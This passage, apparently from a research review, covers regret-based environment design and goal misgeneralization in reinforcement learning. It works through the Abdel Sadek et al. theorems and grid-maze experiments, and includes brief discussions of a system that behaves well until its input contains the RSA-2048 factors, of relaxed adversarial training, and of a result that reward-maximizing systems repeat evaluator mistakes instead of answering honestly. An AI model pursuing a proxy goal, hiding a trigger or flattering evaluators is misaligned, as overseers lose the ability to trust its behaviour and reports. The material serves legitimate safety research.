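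In XLand-Minigrid, NCC clearly beat earlier methods, but only when it used learnability as its score. An NCC run took about three and a half hours, compared with more than nine for Rutherford and colleagues' method and under three for domain randomization. In Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds, NCC beat PLR but did about as well as simple sampling by the new score. The improvement over PLR may therefore come more from the score than from the optimization method.

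NCC's large lead on the worst solvable mazes is still the best evidence that the adversary's objective can work as intended. That experiment used exact regret, which required a simulator that could find the shortest path.

### Where choosing levels has clearly helped

The strongest case for UED comes from level spaces where a random generator produces mostly useless levels. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a space of two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, motors and thrusters. In every puzzle, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. The same rules can describe a walking robot, a pinball table or a lunar lander. Most random puzzles are trivial or impossible. The generator discards those that are solved when the agent does nothing, but there is no practical way to detect the impossible ones.

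Selecting Kinetix puzzles by learnability removes the impossible ones. After five billion steps on random puzzles, the agent solved most of the small hand-designed puzzles it had never seen and some of the medium ones. It improved slowly and unevenly on the largest, perhaps because more of the large random puzzles were impossible. Monette and colleagues cite Kinetix as a setting where domain randomization falls behind. However, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization in Matthews and colleagues' preliminary tests, so selecting levels by learnability helped, but selecting them by the usual regret estimates did not.

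*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports a similar need for selection at large scale. Its agents trained on a vast and varied pool of tasks and could hardly learn when tasks were sampled uniformly. The researchers addressed this in two ways, by testing each new task before training on it and by using a form of robust PLR. Because the agents were meant to adapt over several trials of a task, the regret estimate used only the last trial, so it favoured tasks that were still difficult after the agent had had time to adapt.

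The racing results for robust PLR also favour selection. The blog post *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* counts them among the successes of buffer-based methods, but argues that UED has been shown to work only in level spaces with few parameters. Kinetix weakens that objection, although its designers still had to write a generator that avoided most of the useless levels. A robot simulator that accepts any configuration file would have a far larger level space, almost all of it meaningless.

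The post also objects to minimax regret itself. Training uses a finite number of levels, so a mouse that memorized the best route through each one would have zero regret on all of them. It would satisfy minimax regret but could still get lost in the next maze. Replaying levels makes such memorization easier. The post instead attributes the success of replay methods to prioritizing levels by value loss, which it says discourages the network from learning to tell individual training levels apart.

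A third problem arises when the agent will face only a certain kind of level. In the post's example, plants grow near the exits of caves and lava lies deep inside, so a good agent follows the plants. An adversary looking for hard levels might put lava beside the exits and teach the agent to do the opposite. The proposed remedy, DRED, trains a generative model on a small set of realistic levels and blends pairs of them to create new ones. Agents trained this way did two to three times better than the next best method on harder levels of the same kind. With robust PLR and ACCEL, the training levels became less realistic early in training.

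## The proof that minimax regret rules out goal misgeneralization

Most comparisons of UED methods measure how well an agent performs, not which goal it pursues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent with almost the best possible average return in training may still pursue a proxy goal in deployment and do much worse on the true goal than it could have. An agent with almost the lowest possible worst-case regret can't do this. The proofs are short, and any disagreement is likely to be mostly about their assumptions.

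### Distinguishing levels

Let R be the reward function for the true goal and R̃ the one for a proxy goal. A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal:

optimal policies for R̃ on θ ⊆ optimal policies for R on θ

Training on such a level gives the agent no reason to abandon the proxy goal, because pursuing it perfectly also earns the best true return. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible.

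In the mouse's mazes, the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach both places, the maze is distinguishing. The mouse can pursue the proxy goal perfectly by running to the corner and staying there until the episode ends. It could also visit the corner and then fetch the cheese, but the definition requires only one policy that is perfect for the proxy goal and does badly at getting the cheese.

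Walls can change whether a maze is distinguishing. If they cut off the corner but not the cheese, every policy is equally good for the proxy goal, including those that ignore the cheese, so the maze is distinguishing. If they cut off the cheese, no policy can earn any true reward, so the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

The constant C sets how much return must be at stake for a maze to count as distinguishing. A mouse that never fetches the cheese loses all of the best possible return. With γ at 0.99, this loss exceeds 0.8 if the cheese is at most 23 steps away, so those mazes are 0.8-distinguishing. If the cheese is outside the corner and 30 steps away, the loss is 0.75, and the maze belongs to neither class when C is 0.8.

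Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a setting where C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0 and does the most harm when β is close to 1.

### Theorem 1: a good average permits the wrong goal

The theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, at least one policy within this tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and has an average true return more than βC below the best. The proof constructs such a policy:

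1. On each C-distinguishing level, choose behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal but more than C short of the best true return. The definition guarantees that some exists.
2. On every other level, choose any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal.
3. Combine these choices into one policy. This is possible because the agent sees which level it is in, so its behaviour on one level doesn't restrict its behaviour on another.
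4. In training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.
5. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

Suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is well within the tolerance, but more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in deployment.

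The theorem doesn't cover values of α above ε, but having more distinguishing levels doesn't immediately remove the danger. In this example, the constructed policy falls outside the tolerance once α reaches 0.025, because it loses more than αC in training. But another policy could pursue the proxy goal only on distinguishing levels that make up 2% of training, and behave correctly on the rest. This policy would still be within the tolerance, but would fail badly if deployment consisted mainly of the levels it gets wrong.

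### Theorem 2: low worst-case regret does not

Now suppose that training stops at a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Theorem 2 guarantees that this policy's average return in deployment is within ε of the best. The argument has four steps:

1. Some policy has zero regret on every level. It uses the best behaviour for each level, combined as in the previous proof.
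2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, so a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level.
3. Its average regret over the deployment levels is then also at most ε, whatever their proportions.
4. The zero-regret policy earns the best possible average return in deployment. Average regret is therefore the same as the shortfall from that best average, so the shortfall is at most ε.

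With the same numbers, a minimax regret policy loses at most 0.02 in deployment, compared with more than 0.72 for the proxy policy. This holds even if the ordinary training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, as long as the adversary can choose such levels from the level space.

In the earlier example, the agent had to choose between the careful and habit policies, so some regret was unavoidable. Theorem 2 assumes that the agent could also learn to follow the habit policy in the easy maze and the careful policy in the hard one, which would leave no regret in either.

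The proof uses neither the proxy goal nor α, β or C. A designer therefore doesn't need to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn, and the guarantee also covers failures of competence. However, it limits only how much return the agent loses. If the cheese is ten steps away and passing through the corner adds two steps, the detour reduces the return by about 0.018. A mouse that always makes such detours is within the tolerance of 0.02, even though it still seems to care about the corner.

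### If the adversary is imperfect

Theorem 2 measures regret against a perfect adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria, in which the agent is within ε of its best response to the adversary's current levels and the adversary is within δ of the highest regret it could cause. The agent's best response has zero regret, so its regret on the current levels is at most ε. No other levels can raise this by more than δ, which gives

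loss in deployment ≤ ε + δ

If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, the agent loses at most 0.07. If the adversary instead moves second, after seeing the agent's policy, and always comes within some margin η of the highest regret, the agent loses at most ε + η.

These bounds worsen gradually as the adversary gets weaker, but a practical adversary can be very weak. In the earlier example of an adversary that maximizes learnability and gets stuck on mazes with the cheese in the corner, δ is 1, so the bound is uninformative. A designer also can't calculate δ without knowing the highest regret in the whole level space, which is what the adversary is trying to find.

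### Theorem 3: a weaker bound for hidden levels

If the agent can't see which level it is in, some regret may be irreducible, so the lowest possible worst-case regret may be above zero. Theorem 3 adds a term to the bound to account for this:

g = lowest possible worst-case regret − lowest possible regret in deployment

loss in deployment ≤ ε + g

Suppose the adversary can present the two identical-looking forks described earlier, where the mouse's worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5. In deployment, the mouse meets only mazes it can see completely, so the lowest possible regret there is zero. Then g is 0.5, and with ε at 0.02 the mouse's regret may be as high as 0.52. The best return from cheese at least 67 steps away is below 0.52, so the mouse could ignore all such cheese and its policy would still count as nearly minimax regret.

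If deployment has as much irreducible regret as the adversary's worst levels, g is zero and the original bound applies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a large g undermines the guarantee. They suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues, which keeps reducing regret on the other levels after regret on the worst levels can fall no further.

### How much the second theorem assumes

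Corollary 3 is a converse to Theorem 2 for agents that see the level. It states that a policy is within ε of minimax regret if and only if its average return is within ε of the best on every distribution of levels. The forward direction follows from applying Theorem 2 to each distribution. For the reverse, a policy within ε of the best average return on every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The minimum worst-case regret is zero, so the policy is within ε of minimax regret.

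Abdel Sadek and colleagues take this as a reason to train for minimax regret. Any method that protects an agent against every possible shift must produce a nearly minimax regret policy, even if it wasn't designed to. A designer who knows the deployment distribution only needs a policy that does well on that distribution, even if it does badly elsewhere.

The corollary also has a less favourable implication, which goes beyond the paper's discussion. Both theorems use a tolerance ε, but it is much stricter in Theorem 2. In Theorem 1, an ε of 0.02 limits the average loss, so an agent may fail completely on 2% of its training levels, whereas in Theorem 2 it limits the loss on every level, however rare. An agent that meets this stricter condition already behaves well throughout the level space, so little remains to prove about deployment. The difficulty is now in finding such an agent through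 optimization.

Training for average return could give the same guarantee with a smaller tolerance. Suppose the shares of distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels differ between training and deployment, but the relative frequencies of levels within each group stay the same. If the share of distinguishing levels rises from 1% to 90%, the agent's loss in deployment can be up to 90 times its loss in training. Guaranteeing a deployment loss below 0.02 would then require a training loss below about 0.0002. To protect against every possible deployment distribution, the average loss over N equally likely training levels would have to be at most 0.02/N, which is too small to achieve for a level space as large as the mouse's mazes.

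The choice of objective still matters because it affects how strongly training discourages the wrong goal. If an adversary raises the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 50%, a mouse that runs to the corner can lose up to 0.5 per episode on average, rather than 0.01. This is a good reason to expect an effective adversary to help, but the theorem doesn't establish how close training will get to minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding in the limit of idealized training methods.

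### Possible does not mean likely

Theorem 1 shows that a bad policy can lie within the tolerance, along with the correct one. It doesn't establish which of them training will find. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to favour some solutions over others, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave out of their model.

The constructed policy is also an especially bad case, because on every distinguishing level it pursues the proxy goal in a way that loses a lot of true return. A mouse that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese does just as well on the proxy goal and earns more true reward, so training would somewhat favor it.

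Evidence about inductive bias has to come from experiments such as those of Brown and Young. When an agent's first and second targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agent came to value that feature more. It valued the second target's other feature much less than it would have if the targets had shared nothing. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

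A mouse that first learns to run to the corner might similarly be slow to learn about cheese. If so, an adversary would need to introduce distinguishing levels early. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history by tracking a few hidden variables. A method like this could eventually help estimate how likely the outcome in Theorem 1 is, but they have tested their model only in small mazes with coloured shapes.

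### The reward must be right on rare levels

Both theorems measure the agent's performance by the true goal, so Theorem 2 protects against goal misgeneralization only if the training reward matches that goal on every level the adversary might choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on rare distinguishing levels and still try to encourage safe behaviour.

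An adversary can make such errors more harmful. Suppose the reward program mistakenly rewards the mouse for reaching a yellow ball as well as the cheese, and one maze in 10,000 contains a ball. In one such maze, the ball is five steps away and the cheese is 30. A mouse that fetches the cheese earns 0.75 but would have earned 0.96 by reaching the ball, so it appears to have a regret of 0.21. The adversary would present more mazes like this one and teach the mouse to prefer balls. With random levels, the mouse would rarely see a ball, and the mistake might have almost no effect.

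The same problem arises when people judge an AI system's answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts its evaluators can't check. It proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes the system can learn to predict, every system that is fully capable at earning the reward repeats the evaluator's judgements instead of answering honestly. For example, if an engineer consistently approves programs with a certain bug, a system earns the most reward by approving them too. A regret-maximizing adversary would worsen the problem, because a system that reports the bug appears to have high regret.

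### Deployment must lie inside the level space

Theorem 2 applies to every distribution over the level space, but not to levels outside it. If every maze the adversary can build has the cheese in the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner has zero regret on all of them. It is then following a perfect minimax regret policy, but it may fail in a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

Friedl and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every available training environment, but pursuing one of them elsewhere leads to very poor results under the other. A training method that doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others may then produce one with the wrong goal. Unlike Theorem 1, this result doesn't depend on imperfect optimization. To avoid the problem, a designer needs training environments where the two goals have different optimal policies,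 or a method that favours the right goal for some other reason.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training system can use distinguishing levels once it has identified them, though nobody has to know them in advance. They consider this realistic because simulators and learned environment models can already produce a very wide range of situations. But even a wide range can leave out the distinguishing levels.

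### Whether an adversary can produce the decisive situation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret training to improve as AI does, because a more capable system should also make a more capable adversary, one that could find or build rarer levels with high regret. They note that better training could otherwise make outcomes worse, if it makes a system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

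AI safety researchers have long debated how much an adversary's search for failures can achieve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Paul Christiano, who in 2018 used the term "malign" for failures where a system competently pursues an unintended goal. An adversary could search for situations that cause these failures and add them to training. But finding none would not prove that none exist, because the real world is far more complex than any training process and may produce situations the adversary missed.

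Some situations are also easy to recognize but almost impossible to create. A standard example is a system that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody had published when researchers proposed the example. The system could check the factors with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to build a training level that contained them. Even a more capable adversary might fail to do this. In terms of Theorem 2, a level containing the factors is then either outside the level space or so hard to find that δ stays large.

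Relaxed adversarial training is a proposed way round this. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without creating it. An overseer, which could be a more capable version of the same system with human help, then estimates

penalty = P(the situation arises in deployment) × P(the system behaves unacceptably in it)

and training reduces this penalty. Unlike minimax regret, the penalty takes account of how likely a situation is. The overseer would have to predict what the system would do in a situation that nobody can test, so it would need to understand how the system works internally. The proposal therefore replaces the problem of building decisive situations with the problem of interpreting neural networks, and it works only if the overseer's interpretation is reliable. Most UED methods avoid this second problem by letting the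 agent play each level, which limits them to levels that they can actually build.

### Other objectives, and asking an expert

Abdel Sadek and colleagues think adversaries rewarded for variety or learnability could also reduce goal misgeneralization if they lead to more training on distinguishing levels, but Theorem 2 doesn't cover them. An adversary that minimizes return offers less protection, because it can permit goal misgeneralization when the best possible return on some levels is low. Another approach is to influence inductive bias directly, for example by describing the task to the agent in ordinary language, which Giulio Starace investigated in 2023.

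If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, the agent could ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the CoinRun set-up of Langosco and colleagues, where the coin moves only after training. They let the agent hand individual steps to an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in varying places. On 1,000 test levels, they compared several rules for deciding when to ask.

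The agent performed better with every rule than it did without help. Five of the rules were based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and with these it usually asked only at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than these five rules. It also did about as well as the best rule based on detecting unusual observations, probably because it brought in the expert earlier.

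To check whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. Both did much better than the other methods. The helper that received the game screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other helper received only the internal features of the agent's network, and it called the expert more often when the coin was out of view (13.4%) than when it was visible (6.1%). It seemed to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

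They concluded that the agent's network probably didn't represent the coin. The agent could earn the reward in training without detecting the coin, so training did little to teach the network to recognize it. This limits any method that relies on the agent to detect that something is wrong, because if training included no distinguishing levels, the agent may be unable to detect the difference.

An expert's time is also expensive, so an agent that asks constantly is of little use. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark for studying when an agent should act alone and when it should hand over control. The agent has to learn when to ask for help without any contact with the expert during training.

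## Experiments on goal misgeneralization in grid worlds

The theorems describe which policies a training objective permits, but not which ones a neural network learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the learned policies in three maze environments where they could control how often training levels distinguished the true goal from a proxy goal. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, the two regret-based methods that keep a buffer of levels.

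### Three mazes with built-in proxies

All three environments share the 13-by-13 grid, full view and 128-step limit of the mouse's maze. The generators put a wall on each square with 25% probability.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a random square |
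| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, so a mouse that goes to the dish when the cheese is elsewhere gets no reward.

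In Keys and Chests, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. When keys are scarce, picking up every key is nearly always sensible. When there are ten keys and only three chests, a mouse that seeks keys for their own sake makes long detours to collect keys it can't use. The discount factor was 0.999 in all three environments, so a detour of 30 steps lowers the value of a later chest by only about 3%. Hoarding keys therefore reduces the mouse's return mainly when it runs out of time.

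The division into ordinary and distinguishing levels is approximate. For example, walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the mazes with randomly placed cheese. In Keys and Chests, some layouts put all the keys on the way to the chests, so the agent can collect them without a detour.

### How the comparison worked

The researchers mixed the two kinds of level, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the generator's output. They also ran each method with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. After training, they tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels to reproduce the shift from training to deployment in the theorems.

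Robust PLR and ACCEL each ran with two ways of scoring levels:

- **Exact score:** the best possible return on the level minus the agent's current average return there. A shortest-path algorithm supplied the best possible return in the two cheese environments. In Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.
- **Practical score:** the highest return that the agent had ever got on the level minus its current average return there. This resembles MaxMC but uses the agent's actual results in place of the critic's predictions.

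ACCEL made 12 random edits to each level it copied. In the main experiments, these edits could change walls or starting positions but not the kind of level. In the cheese environments, they never moved the cheese. ACCEL could therefore produce more distinguishing levels only from those the generator had supplied.

Each agent trained on 200 million steps in the two cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests, not counting the episodes that the regret-based methods used only for scoring. With the chosen settings, both of these methods played about three episodes for every one that trained the agent. On one A100 graphics processor, their runs took around 80 minutes in the cheese environments and 110 in Keys and Chests, compared with 40 and 60 for domain randomization. All the experiments, including the additional ones below, used about 3,900 hours of processor time.

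### Wrong goal or poor navigation?

A low return on distinguishing levels could simply mean that the agent can't find its way through unfamiliar mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two further measurements to rule this out.

The first test used ordinary levels. Every method did well on them in both cheese environments, regardless of the share of distinguishing levels in training. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except for agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests.

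They then scored the agents on distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, which they never used as a reward in training. The mouse got 1 for its first visit to the corner, or for reaching the dish. In Keys and Chests, they recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried. Agents that did badly on the true goal did well on the proxy, so they could still navigate but went to the wrong place.

The evidence is weaker in Keys and Chests. Carrying more than three keys suggests hoarding, since no test level has more than three chests, but a mouse that struggles to find chests would also accumulate keys. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show how the networks represented either goal.

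### How rare the revealing levels could be

Agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, both regret-based methods worked at 1% with either score, and some combinations of method and score worked at lower shares.

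ACCEL with the exact score was the most robust combination. It remained robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. Robust PLR with the practical score was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods, although ACCEL with the practical score failed seriously in Keys and Chests.

At a share of 0.001%, ACCEL's generator would have supplied only about 16 mazes with randomly placed cheese in a 200-million-step run. This is a rough estimate. The researchers ran 256 simulations in parallel for about 6,100 rounds of training, so the generator supplied about 1.6 million mazes in total if each simulation received a new one whenever ACCEL called on the generator. Agents trained with domain randomization at a share of 1% would have seen about 16,000 mazes with randomly placed cheese in Cheese in the Corner, and they still learned the wrong goal.

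The difference lies in how often the agent trained on those mazes. Distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the levels the adversary chose than of those the generator produced, as the argument for minimax regret predicts. The only exception was Keys and Chests with the practical score.

However, the adversary's share of distinguishing levels fell with the generator's, and every combination other than ACCEL with the exact score eventually failed. An ideal adversary would find the high-regret levels no matter how rare they were. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, neither method could correct the agent, because the permitted edits couldn't create any.

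The calculation also suggests that the agent generalized beyond the mazes ACCEL found. Edited copies of 16 mazes would contain at most 16 different cheese positions, yet the test mazes had cheese all over the grid. In a separate experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the distinguishing training levels to cheese in a small region around the corner, then tested agents with cheese anywhere. Domain randomization did poorly at every region size they tried. The regret-based methods raised the share of these levels and sometimes produced agents that also went to cheese outside the region.

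### Why the practical score failed in Keys and Chests

ACCEL with the practical score did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. The score depends on the agent occasionally getting a high return by luck. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse heading for the corner may run into the cheese on the way, and one such success shows that the maze is solvable. In a Keys and Chests level with ten keys and three chests, a high return requires finding several scarce chests before time runs out, which rarely happens by chance.

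The following made-up numbers show how this reverses the ranking of two levels.

| Level | Best possible return | Best return seen | Current average | True regret | Practical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The agent has far more to learn on the level with few chests, but the score used in practice is higher for the other level. ACCEL then edits and copies that other level, which spreads the error through the buffer. Robust PLR has the same scoring error but doesn't make edited copies, and it performed less badly. Domain randomization doesn't use a score, so the agent continues to see distinguishing levels at the rate the generator produces them.

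The exact score fixed the problem, so the weakness was in estimating regret, not in maximizing it. When exact regret is unavailable, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a second agent, as PAIRED does, or using a critic's predictions. The MNA score of Mead and colleagues takes the second approach, and agents trained with it did better than those trained with MaxMC in mazes that required a key. But those experiments tested whether the agent could learn a skill, not which goal it learned. A critic that has learned to value keys instead of chests could still mislead the adversary.

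### Letting edits create new distinguishing levels

The researchers also varied what ACCEL's edits could do. The table describes the four versions for Cheese in the Corner, where α is the fraction of the generator's levels that are distinguishing.

| Version | What the 12 edits do to the cheese |
|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | Never move it |
| Constant | The last edit places it at random with probability α, and otherwise in the corner |
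| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of placing it by the same rule |
| Unrestricted | The last edit always places it at random |

The constant version was less robust than the identity version. With α at 1%, for example, it moves the cheese back to the corner in 99% of the copies it makes of a revealing maze. The binomial version leaves the cheese where it is in about 35% of copies, and its performance fell between the other two. In Keys and Chests with the practical score, the binomial version did as badly as the identity version.

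With either score, the unrestricted version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the generator produced none. In Keys and Chests, its last edit gave the level either many keys or many chests, with equal probability. Agents trained this way could learn the true goal even when the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

This confirms that an adversary needs a way to reach the distinguishing levels, whether through the generator or edits. It is weaker evidence that an adversary can discover a problem nobody foresaw. Moving the cheese at random turns almost any maze into a distinguishing level, so the edits were mostly responsible for finding these levels. The researchers didn't report training on edited levels without scoring, which would have shown how much the regret score contributed.

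### More training for the baseline

The regret-based methods simulated about three times as many steps as domain randomization, so some of their advantage could have come from the extra computation. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore extended the regret-based runs to 500 million training steps and domain randomization to 1.5 billion, with three random seeds each.

Longer training helped domain randomization a little. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training levels, its agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, more training brought diminishing returns. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization was less robust than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. Those methods would have simulated about 600 million steps by then, so their extra simulated steps don't explain their lead.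 The researchers tested longer training only in the environment where domain randomization had done best.

### Making the dish harder to ignore

The agent receives each maze as a stack of grids, each marking one type of object. In Cheese on a Dish, one grid marks the cheese and six identical grids mark the dish. The researchers added the extra dish grids to produce a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because the two objects are otherwise interchangeable to the network.

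With a single grid for the dish, every method was fairly robust, including domain randomization, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies of this grid made domain randomization much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversary raised the share of distinguishing levels by about the same amount regardless of the number of copies.

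The proof that average-return training permits the wrong goal applies equally to all these versions, since the copies give the agent no new information. However, the network learned to follow the dish more easily in some versions than in others. The share of revealing levels that domain randomization needs therefore depends heavily on the network's inductive bias, and the 1% and 10% figures shouldn't be carried over to other tasks. The result is encouraging for the regret-based methods, because their training overcame a bias that the adversary had no information about.

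### Blind spots behind a good average

Minimax regret gives a guarantee for every level, while most of the results above are averages. To look for individual failures, the researchers took one trained agent for each combination of method and training mix in Cheese in the Corner. They tested each agent on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese.

Mice trained with more advanced methods or more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more positions. But some still had blind spots, or positions where they failed, so they had not reached a minimax regret policy even if their average return was good. The experiments used a single wall layout and one training run per setting, so they can't show how common blind spots are, but they do show that a high average return doesn't establish the theorem's guarantee.

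### Training against a return-minimizing adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also examined maximin, which judges a policy by its lowest return. Their Theorem 4 shows that it offers little protection when some levels have a low best possible return. Let *v* be the best return that any policy can get on the worst of these levels. The theorem says that some maximin policy earns only this much on each deployment level θ:

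floor(θ) = the lowest V(π; θ) that is still at least *v*

The proof constructs this policy to do as well as possible on the adversary's levels and no better than the floor on all others. The policy's lowest return is *v*, the most any policy can guarantee, so it satisfies maximin. If the level space includes an unsolvable maze, *v* is 0, so even a mouse that never moves satisfies maximin, as in the earlier example with three mazes. The theorem is about low returns in general, and its policy need not pursue the proxy goal.

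The result depends on the unsolvable mazes. With a discount factor of 0.999, even cheese 128 steps away allows a return of about 0.88. If the designer removed every unsolvable maze, *v* would be at least 0.88, and an exact maximin policy would have to reach the cheese reliably in every remaining maze.

The researchers then trained agents with robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, replacing the regret score with the negative of the agent's return. These agents did badly on both distinguishing and ordinary levels, so they had failed to learn the task rather than learned the wrong goal.

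In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the maximin adversary's buffer for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary mazes. The figure fell to around 50% as the share of distinguishing levels rose. (The paper gives the 50% for a share of zero, which looks like a mistake for one.) Adversaries that maximized regret quickly removed unsolvable mazes from their buffers. The researchers think the maximin agents failed mainly because they almost never received a reward to learn from, which can also happen in solvable mazes that are too hard for an untrained agent.

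### The corner as a stage in learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), is the closest follow-up. It studies how agents change during ordinary training in a simplified Cheese in the Corner with no inner walls, and doesn't test an adversary. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts worked on both this paper and the 2025 experiments.

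In a typical run, the cheese was on a random square in 60% of episodes and in the corner in the rest. The mouse went through three stages:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the corner by a shortest route, passing through the cheese when this required no detour.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

Each stage was long, and the transitions between stages were quick. An agent can therefore seek the corner for much of its training even when most levels reveal the true goal. If training had stopped during the second stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal. With some settings, particularly when the discount factor was 0.99 and randomly placed cheese was more common, the agent skipped the second stage.

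Elliott and colleagues explain these stages as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. They measured a policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient, which reflects roughly how precisely the network's weights must be set to keep the policy's performance. In 25 runs, it averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. For an idealized Bayesian learner, they derived the amount of data *n* at which a more complex policy with lower regret becomes preferable:

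n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Regret here means the average shortfall over the training levels, not the worst case. The formula suggests one reason an adversary helps. A mouse that runs to the corner loses return only when the cheese is elsewhere, so its average regret is proportional to the share of such levels. If the adversary raises that share from 1% to 50%, the regret difference grows fiftyfold and *n*/log *n* falls to a fiftieth. This assumes the complexities stay the same and a neural network behaves like the idealized learner. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between the two is still unknown.

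Their account is also consistent with longer training having little effect on domain randomization. When the revealing levels are very rare, the simpler policy loses so little return that the agent needs an enormous amount of data to abandon it.

### How far the results reach

The evidence comes from small mazes and from agents that trained from scratch and saw everything relevant, none of which was a language model. The researchers knew each proxy goal in advance and built the levels around it, so the level space was certain to contain clear counterexamples. The regret scores didn't use that knowledge, which matters because an adversary is most useful when nobody knows the proxy. But the researchers looked for only one proxy in each environment, so an agent that passed the test might have learned another wrong goal that these levels don't reveal.

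The experiments also can't distinguish a merely unhelpful agent from a harmful one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that measuring a shortfall from the best possible result misses this distinction. They propose comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. In these mazes, the lowest possible return is 0, which a mouse also earns by standing still, so an agent with the wrong goal can waste an opportunity but can't make anything worse. A test of harm would need levels where pursuing the proxy destroys something of value.

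No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The three environments are available in the public code library *jaxgmg* and run fast enough for a small laboratory to repeat the main comparisons. The library's documentation describes it as unfinished research code and lists a working training program only for Cheese in the Corner, so repeating the Keys and Chests result would take more work.

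## Applying regret-based environment design to language-model agents

A language model can write a training environment as a program, so an adversary that uses one can vary far more than the positions of walls and cheese in a grid. The agent can also be a language model. In 2024, a method called eva used estimated regret to choose which prompts to develop into new training prompts for a language model. Two systems from 2026 generate complete interactive environments, whose state changes with each action the agent takes.

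### How SPADE works

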